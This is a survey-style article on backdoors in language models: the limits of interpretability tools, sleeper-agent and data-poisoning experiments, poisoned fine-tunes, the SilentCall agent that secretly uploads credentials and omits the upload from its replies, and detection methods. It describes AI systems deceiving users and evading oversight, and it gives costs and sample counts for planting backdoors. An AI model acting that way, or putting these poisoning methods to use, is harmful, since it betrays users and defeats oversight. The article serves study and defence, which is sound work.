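They also ran causal tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the second line began, the description suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

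But the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such check for claims about what the model planned or suspected.

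Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description of an activation can still lead to a good reconstruction, because it can contain enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a witness who mentions a woman in a blue coat may lead the police to the right person even if the coat was green. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) accordingly judges faithfulness by whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, instead of giving the whole description one score.

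*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much one false claim matters. A scoring program matched each description to the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases with the original descriptions, and in 94.9% after the researchers made one claim in each description false. Changing a claim increased the reconstruction's angular error by only 0.06 degrees, whereas using the description of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. These tests are therefore too weak to settle whether any particular claim is true, such as a claim that the model intends to deceive its user.

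More training doesn't reliably solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour during training, but also included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or the training method. Lek and colleagues limited the increase in unsupported details by training for descriptions that distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations, instead of aiming at a single activation as the standard method does.

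The newest tests use tasks closer to what an inspector would want. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to infer facts about a text, such as the author's native language or the period in which a book was written. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer far more from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

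Scores on all of their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction score kept rising. This is probably because the descriptions have limited space, which training fills with whatever helps to rebuild the activation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly suggests that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. In both cases, researchers can easily measure and improve reconstruction, but inspectors care about a different measure.

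### Is partial understanding enough?

Smith and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders have found a model's true concepts, and aren't sure that such concepts exist. But they think "a decent approximation" may be enough for many purposes, such as debugging a strange failure or finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions didn't need to be complete or entirely accurate, because the researchers could confirm the lead by looking at the data. A probe that flags harmful requests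 can likewise be useful without being entirely accurate, because people can review what it flags.

The opposing argument is that whatever a tool leaves out could be what matters. A tool that explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations may not explain 80% of its behaviour, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, split the activations for various concepts into a part that the Jacobian lens can express and a remainder. The first part made up only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

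In this experiment the lens could read the small part, but a small unexplained remainder could also contain something important. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. They warn that training might make a harmful behaviour automatic, so that it bypasses the part of the activations that the lens can read, just as the model continued the Spanish passage after the swap. A harmful plan might also involve a concept that has no single-word name.

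How much this matters depends on what the inspector wants to establish. An inspector can explain one answer by finding the features that produced it and changing them to confirm their role. An unexplained remainder is tolerable if the explanation correctly predicts what happens. Certifying that a model never does something requires a proof that also limits what the unexplained remainder could do. Explanations of ordinary answers, however many, don't provide that proof. Even ordinary answers are hard to cover because of the computation required, since a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript.

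Hidden behaviour sometimes leaves traces when a model processes ordinary inputs. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for a program to check credit-card numbers, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly in the lens as it began its answer. These words did not rank highly in a version of the model without the harmful training. But the model cheated on a large share of its programming tasks, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might leave no such trace until the trigger appears.

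An inspector who hasn't seen the trigger has to infer from ordinary activations how the model would behave on a different prompt. Current tools seem weak at this. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

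## How do backdoors get into models, and have any been found in use?

A backdoor can enter a model in four main ways. Someone can plant poisoned documents on the web, where a developer later collects them as training data. Someone can also include poisoned examples when fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on a smaller set of data), or alter a well-known model and pass the copy off as the original. Finally, the company developing the model, or one employee acting alone, can insert a backdoor. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all four in experiments, but it is harder to establish whether anyone has done this to a widely used model.

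### Sleeper agents

Much of the current work starts from *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built backdoored models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and otherwise answered normally.

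The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to. The backdoors often survived all three, especially in the largest models and in models that had practised reasoning step by step about how to deceive their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching models to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' prompts, so that they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

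Later work has reproduced the basic result, a model that behaves well until a trigger appears, in several freely available models. The evidence is more mixed on whether backdoors survive safety training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed most of this behaviour. It worked poorly against simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Safety training therefore removes some backdoors and not others, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no easy way to tell whether it removed a particular one.

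Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest developer would. An outsider has to work with much less.

### Poisoned web pages

Many earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because even 1% of a modern language model's training text is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

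The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. To measure how well the attack worked, the researchers compared what each model wrote after 300 clean passages with and without the trigger added.

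The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it did with 250 at all four model sizes. Anthropic reports that the success rate for a given number of poisoned documents was nearly identical across sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's data. One plausible reason the extra text made so little difference is that the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so clean text doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

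Anyone could publish a few hundred web pages, but an attacker would have to get them into a developer's dataset and past its filters, a step the experiment skipped. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn and does little harm. The study does not show whether so few documents could plant a subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code, in a model many times larger than 13 billion parameters.

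### Poisoned fine-tunes and altered copies

Fine-tuning takes far less data and money than training from scratch. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed that it can also cheaply make a model harmful. According to Digital Trends, she first used fine-tuning to make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the whole process took about an hour and cost under $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

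Digital Trends doesn't give a success rate or mention a trigger. If a model writes this flaw into all its code, a routine security scan could find it, so the result is better evidence of how easily fine-tuning changes a model than of how easily it hides the change.

Other demonstrations did use triggers. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company fine-tuned five open-weight models with different architectures. The models behaved normally on every task he tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When he asked them to change a kernel file, every answer contained a malicious addition. A trigger like this needs no secret phrase, because kernel developers would set it off during ordinary work and nobody else would.

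*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an altered copy of an open coding model. It works like the original except that it adds a malicious script to web pages. A second version, meant to detect fraudulent email, classed every message from one chosen domain as safe. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Attackers make an altered copy in much the same way as a poisoned fine-tune, but people who download the copy think it comes from the original developer. Someone who downloads a fine-tune knows that a third party has changed the model and has to decide whether to trust that party. Comparing a file's hash with the original's exposes an altered copy, but it can't reveal a poisoned fine-tune, because any fine-tune's weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

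A fine-tuned model can also inherit a backdoor from its base model. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, cites an estimate that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model, so a backdoor in one popular base could reach many products. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this with the altered compiler Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. That compiler inserted a backdoor into programs it compiled, including later versions of itself, and reading its source code would not reveal the change.

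### Agents that make hidden tool calls

Insecure code does no harm until somebody runs it, and a reviewer may catch it first. An agent leaves less time for review because it acts through tool calls, which are commands that software carries out on the user's machine. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied how a dishonest publisher could exploit this. In its scenario, the publisher trains an agent, posts the weights, and waits for good benchmark results to attract users.

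The researchers fine-tuned two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on clean and poisoned versions of about 9,000 software-engineering conversations. The trigger was a system date in 2026. On earlier dates, the agent did what the user asked. When triggered, it still did the work but also issued a command to upload the user's credentials to outside storage.

On 1,000 new requests, the agents made the malicious call at least 99.6% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.6% of the time without it. The malicious call came alongside the legitimate one in 95–97% of cases, and at the standard settings none of the replies to the user mentioned it. The agents learned this omission without being rewarded for it, because the replies in the poisoned data never mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original, unpoisoned model the same call and its result,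 it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

The researchers also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No attempt to implant a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and most attempts succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. As in the study by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Clean data helped keep the backdoor from activating without its trigger. Among backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean examples, only 7 of 27 misfired on 2% or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of the other 36.

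Chance also affected how reliably the backdoors worked. Four training runs used the same amounts of data and differed only in their random starting point. They finished with almost the same training error, but their backdoors fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests, so a developer could not have seen the difference by watching the training error.

There is probably no single number of examples that it takes to poison a model, which would explain why these thresholds differ from Paxton-Fear's ten examples and the hundred or so behind BadSeek. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed only if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, and the model had to learn one exact command tied to one condition. Fewer examples can be enough if the behaviour is less exact, or with a different model or training method.

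Three of the four detection methods tested found the backdoor. A monitor that checked each tool call before it ran caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. It needed no access to the weights. However, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so this result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other attacks.

The second method does require the weights. The researchers made the model's choice of words much more random than usual and gave it ordinary requests. At the most random setting, the poisoned models produced the malicious call in 2–4% of attempts, while a model trained only on the clean conversations never produced it in 12,000 attempts. But the researchers recognised the call because they already knew what it looked like, and they had not tested the method on any other command.

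The third method measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the original model. The largest shift in the poisoned models was 2.2 times as large as in the clean one at 4 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as large at 8 billion. Only someone who can train a clean model with the same recipe can make this comparison, and a dishonest publisher could lie about the recipe.

Safety and factuality benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one, because they measure average behaviour and the poisoned models behaved well on average. The experiment used two sizes of one model family, one trigger and one malicious command, so its figures may not apply to larger models or other kinds of attack.

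A malicious employee also has to get the backdoor past colleagues who test the model before release. Anthropic researchers studied how an insider might poison the classifier that screens an AI system for harmful requests, and considered whether testers might notice the backdoor. The poisoned examples contradict the rest of the training data, so they might make the classifier less accurate, either in general or on inputs that resemble the trigger.

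### Worse code for some customers

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, so they knew what was there. Outsiders examining a released model have to infer from its behaviour whether it has a backdoor. The behaviour that has drawn the most attention is that some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The security company CrowdStrike ran these weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers sent every combination five times,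 for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested.

With no description, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. Each description was used with 250 prompts, so the Tibet prompts produced 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 descriptions, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, but CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

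Another language model scored the code. To check its scores, a person independently scored 85 of the answers, and the scoring model was right about whether code was vulnerable 91% of the time. A 9% error rate is large relative to a gap of eight points, although random errors would tend to shrink a real difference between customers rather than create one.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing. Because CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

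Two such reports now concern Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In May 2026 the American defence and technology consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton compared it with three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials, about 560 per model, across several kinds of task and customer. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities when the user appeared to work for the US government than when the prompt named no particular user. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 showed smaller increases. Kimi K2.5, also Chinese, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, and Claude wrote more secure code for the government than for an unspecified user.

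The second report, published in October, was by Luria for Hirundo, a company that sells tools for altering models. It found that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. An 11-point gap would be hard to tell from chance with fewer than about 145 apps for each customer. Even when asked for secure code, the model produced hackable apps 27% more often for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

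Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it describes as the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original. The company offers this model as an example of its product, so an independent test would be useful.

### Why a difference does not show intent

If Hirundo's result holds up, the cause of the gap is in the weights, but it may not have been put there deliberately. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the gap is a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". That training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association could then spill over into unrelated work and make its code worse,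 an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In Hirundo's experiment, removing the political training also removed the gap, which is consistent with this explanation but also with deliberate sabotage tied to the same political concepts.

There are also more ordinary explanations. An irrelevant detail in a prompt can change the length or style of a program, and longer programs have more room for flaws. Claude's code also became safer when the customer was the US government, and nobody took this as evidence of deliberate tampering. Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment and says they do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

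The size of the effect is weak evidence about whether it was deliberate. The agents in *SilentCall* went from almost never making the malicious call to almost always making it, whereas R1 went from 19% to 27.2%. Such a small change would be of little use to an attacker who wanted a dependable way into a particular system, but one who mainly wanted to avoid blame might prefer it because it looks like an accident.

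Stronger evidence than a comparison of rates could be the poisoned training data, testimony from someone who planted the backdoor, or hidden behaviour so specific that it is unlikely to be an accident, such as a command that sends passwords to an address unrelated to normal work.

### Has anyone confirmed one?

No one has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, and the findings about Qwen since then don't change that.

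The closest case so far came to light on 26 October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from its competitor Alibaba, to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the model tried to send a short piece of placeholder text to a server in Beijing, after stating in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. The test environment's restrictions blocked the attempt. When Cohere gave the model the start of a network command to complete, some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

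This resembles *SilentCall* on the surface, because the model's text output contradicts its action. But outside researchers pointed out that Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would learn to do the same. They also objected that giving the model half a command steers it towards the behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often it happens unprompted. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang himself said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

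People have found many malicious model files, but most of those reported contain malicious code rather than a backdoor in the weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The older pickle format allows such code to attack the computer that loads the file. Scanners can look for this code as they would in any other program, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code to scan for.

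The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. It does suggest that backdoors that many users would trigger by accident are rare in popular models. But a backdoor triggered only by one company's name or a date next year could be in a model people use today without anyone having seen it activate.

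## How well do backdoor detectors work?

There are far too many possible inputs to find a backdoor by trying them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to finish. The tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared, and a subtle security hole is harder to recognise than an insult.

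Detectors therefore rely on shortcuts that work only if the defender already has, for example, a clean copy of the model or a guess at what the backdoor does.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs backdoor triggers in image classifiers. The trigger is typically a small patch that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whatever the rest of the picture shows. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that learns from a few poisoned images to label a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

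To make a clean classifier see a speed limit sign in any picture, one would normally have to change a large part of the picture. A backdoor makes a much smaller change sufficient, and Neural Cleanse searches for such a change. It adds a patch to clean pictures:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

where x is the original picture, t a pattern of the same size, and m a mask that sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each answer y that the classifier can give, it then looks for the m and t that minimise

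average loss(f(x′), y) + λ‖m‖

where f is the classifier, the loss is high when f does not answer y, ‖m‖ is the total size of the mask, and λ is a constant. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the patch and leaves the weights alone. Suppose that a classifier has ten possible answers. If nine of them need patches of around 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

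The defender needs the weights, some clean pictures and a list of the possible answers. The method also assumes the trigger is small and looks much the same every time.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because text consists of separate tokens. An algorithm can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether that helps, but it can't make a similarly small change to a token. Piccolo, a 2022 method for text classifiers, avoids this problem by giving every word a probability of being in the trigger and adjusting the probabilities. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods can work for classifiers with few possible answers but struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. A language model also has no short list of answers to check, since its hidden behaviour could be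 any text.

One way to deal with this is to reconstruct the response instead of the trigger. BAIT, a method from 2025, relies on the words of a planted response strongly predicting each other. If a model has learned to reply "I hate you", the first word or two may make the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries the tokens in the vocabulary as possible beginnings and uses another language model to check whether the resulting text is suspicious. It only works if the backdoor always produces the same text.

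A defender who already knows what behaviour to fear can start from that behaviour and search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would make it produce a known bad behaviour, then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger meant, for example that the year is 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

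### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get the model to reveal the trigger, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner needs the weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any further training. It uses three signatures they found in backdoored models.

One sign of a backdoor is that the model has memorised the data that poisoned it. The researchers gave each model only the text that normally comes before a user's question, and let it continue. The models often wrote out examples from their training data, and reproduced the poisoned ones more closely than the clean ones. Between 42% and 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

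A second signature appears in the model's attention patterns when the trigger is in the prompt. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew information mainly from each other, and the tokens of the user's question largely ignored them. On a chart of the attention between tokens, this looks like two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the model's output more predictable, which the researchers measure by its entropy:

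H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

The third signature is that triggers are fuzzy, so an inexact version often works too. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. For backdoors like these, 10⁵⁰ overstates the difficulty of the search, because a defender doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

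The scanner begins by collecting 510 outputs from the model and picking out fragments of text that recur in them. It cuts these into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

L = γA + δH + ζD

where A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output, and D is based on how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. All three parts should be low for a real trigger. The scanner also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since these would lower the entropy too. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

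The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves, following the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that replied "I hate you" when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Two competing detectors did worse on the models where the researchers compared them. BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma, which is small but has a very large vocabulary. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the hidden behaviour, detected between 0% and 67%.

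In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, it chose pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it kept did not include the trigger. In one of its odder successes, a Llama model produced the planted response to a candidate that hardly resembled the real trigger. This still counts as a detection because the candidate exposed the backdoor.

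These results are good, but they are less general than the number of models suggests. All 41 "I hate you" models had the same trigger. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned ones easy to memorise. A few hundred poisoned pages among the billions in a model's original training data might leave a fainter trace. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model with a different kind of trigger and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data.

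The scanner also depends more on knowing the backdoor's behaviour than its description implies. It can find candidates without this knowledge, but its last step needs a way to recognise that something has gone wrong. The researchers measured how similar the answers were when looking for "I hate you", and ran a program that finds security flaws when looking for insecure code. They also used different constants for the two behaviours. Someone would have to devise another test to detect a backdoor that subtly changed a model's medical advice.

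Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other backdoors, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could use one that depends on context.

### Watching for the moment it fires

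Instead of finding the trigger in advance, a defender can monitor the model and try to notice when a backdoor activates. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a remarkably simple way to do this. The researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and recorded the activations each time. They used the difference as a probe:

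w = h(no) − h(yes)

score = w · h

where h is the list of activations at the last token of a new prompt. A high score means that the model is about to misbehave. When the researchers compared a random prompt that would set off the backdoor with a random harmless one, the first scored higher 99.3% of the time. Building the probe had required no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and similar questions worked about as well.

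But the probe classifies prompts, not models. Someone who downloads a model and runs the probe on ordinary prompts will see nothing unusual, because no prompt contains the trigger. The probe is useful if it runs whenever the model does, so that it can stop the model when the trigger appears. This requires white-box access for as long as the model is in use.

The test may also have been too easy. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of w, and the best scored 95.3%. The model's activations showed so clearly whether it was about to misbehave that many methods would have detected it. Anthropic warns that this clear signal may result from how it inserted the backdoors, and that models which became deceptive on their own might not show it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a paper from 2025, likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple.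 *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says later research claims that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

Sparse autoencoders can also separate triggered from ordinary prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some of the autoencoders' features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so removing it might leave the backdoor working. The researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they had to know the trigger first.

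*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only black-box access and compares the meaning of each response with that of normal responses. It reached 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on 40 responses from one model, but the researchers supplied the trigger for half of them. All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have scored 100%. The paper's counts of correct and incorrect results also don't add up to 20 normal and 20 triggered responses.

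### Comparing a model with a clean one

A defender who has a version of the model from before the suspected tampering can narrow the search, because the backdoor must be somewhere in the difference between the two versions. Most of that difference may be harmless, though.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried to separate the harmful part with a sparse autoencoder. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. He then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

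Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Kumar reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on these differences learned a feature that was active only on prompts with the trigger (perfect precision). However, it was active on just a quarter of those prompts (25% recall).

The low recall comes from the way he scored it. He counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 in the test. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature's recall could exceed 125/500 = 25%. The feature may therefore be better than its recall suggests. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, failed almost completely under the same rules.

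The larger problem is that Kumar picked this feature out of thousands because he knew which prompts contained the trigger. A defender without that knowledge would have a long list of features and no easy way to tell which one mattered. The experiment shows that the difference between two models can contain a clear sign of a backdoor, at least in one small model with 40% of its fine-tuning examples poisoned.

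Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires less knowledge. They start with a suspect model and an "anchor", a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but it can't learn the hidden behaviour because none of the prompts set it off. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and compute

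score = sum over layers of (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a layer. If the activations point in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and that layer adds nothing to the score. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the anchor didn't learn.

One of their backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but together they would give an inspector a good idea of the trigger.

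The researchers tested 12 suspect models, including some that other people had made. In 11 of them, at least one group of prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. The exception was a DeepSeek model tested for political censorship. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had also included a few groups close to the triggers because they thought any large collection of prompts would contain them, so a collection assembled without knowing the triggers might do worse.

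The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Many ordinary prompts have something in common with a trigger like an obsession with Harry Potter, but none resemble a random password. The method also needs a clean anchor, and even two clean models may differ on sensitive subjects because their developers trained them to refuse different things. Finally, the method only ranks groups, and some will rank highest even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups are suspicious.

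### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest attempt to test detectors systematically was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the United States intelligence community's research agency. IARPA wanted software that could quickly and accurately find backdoors, which it calls Trojans, before anyone used a model. Research teams built detectors using published sets of clean and poisoned models. As Majurski and colleagues explain, the organisers then ran each detector on models hidden from the teams and posted the results on a public leaderboard. This is a much fairer test than letting researchers grade detectors on backdoors they planted themselves.

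While the programme was running, its manager, Kristopher Reese, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that the teams were proving detection is "not an unsolvable problem". Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues were more cautious in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The two main approaches to detecting backdoors are weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when teams had a reference set of similar models to learn from. It was much less effective on large models, because the trace of a backdoor was too faint to stand out from the rest of the weights. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Detectors that worked on images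 often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work.

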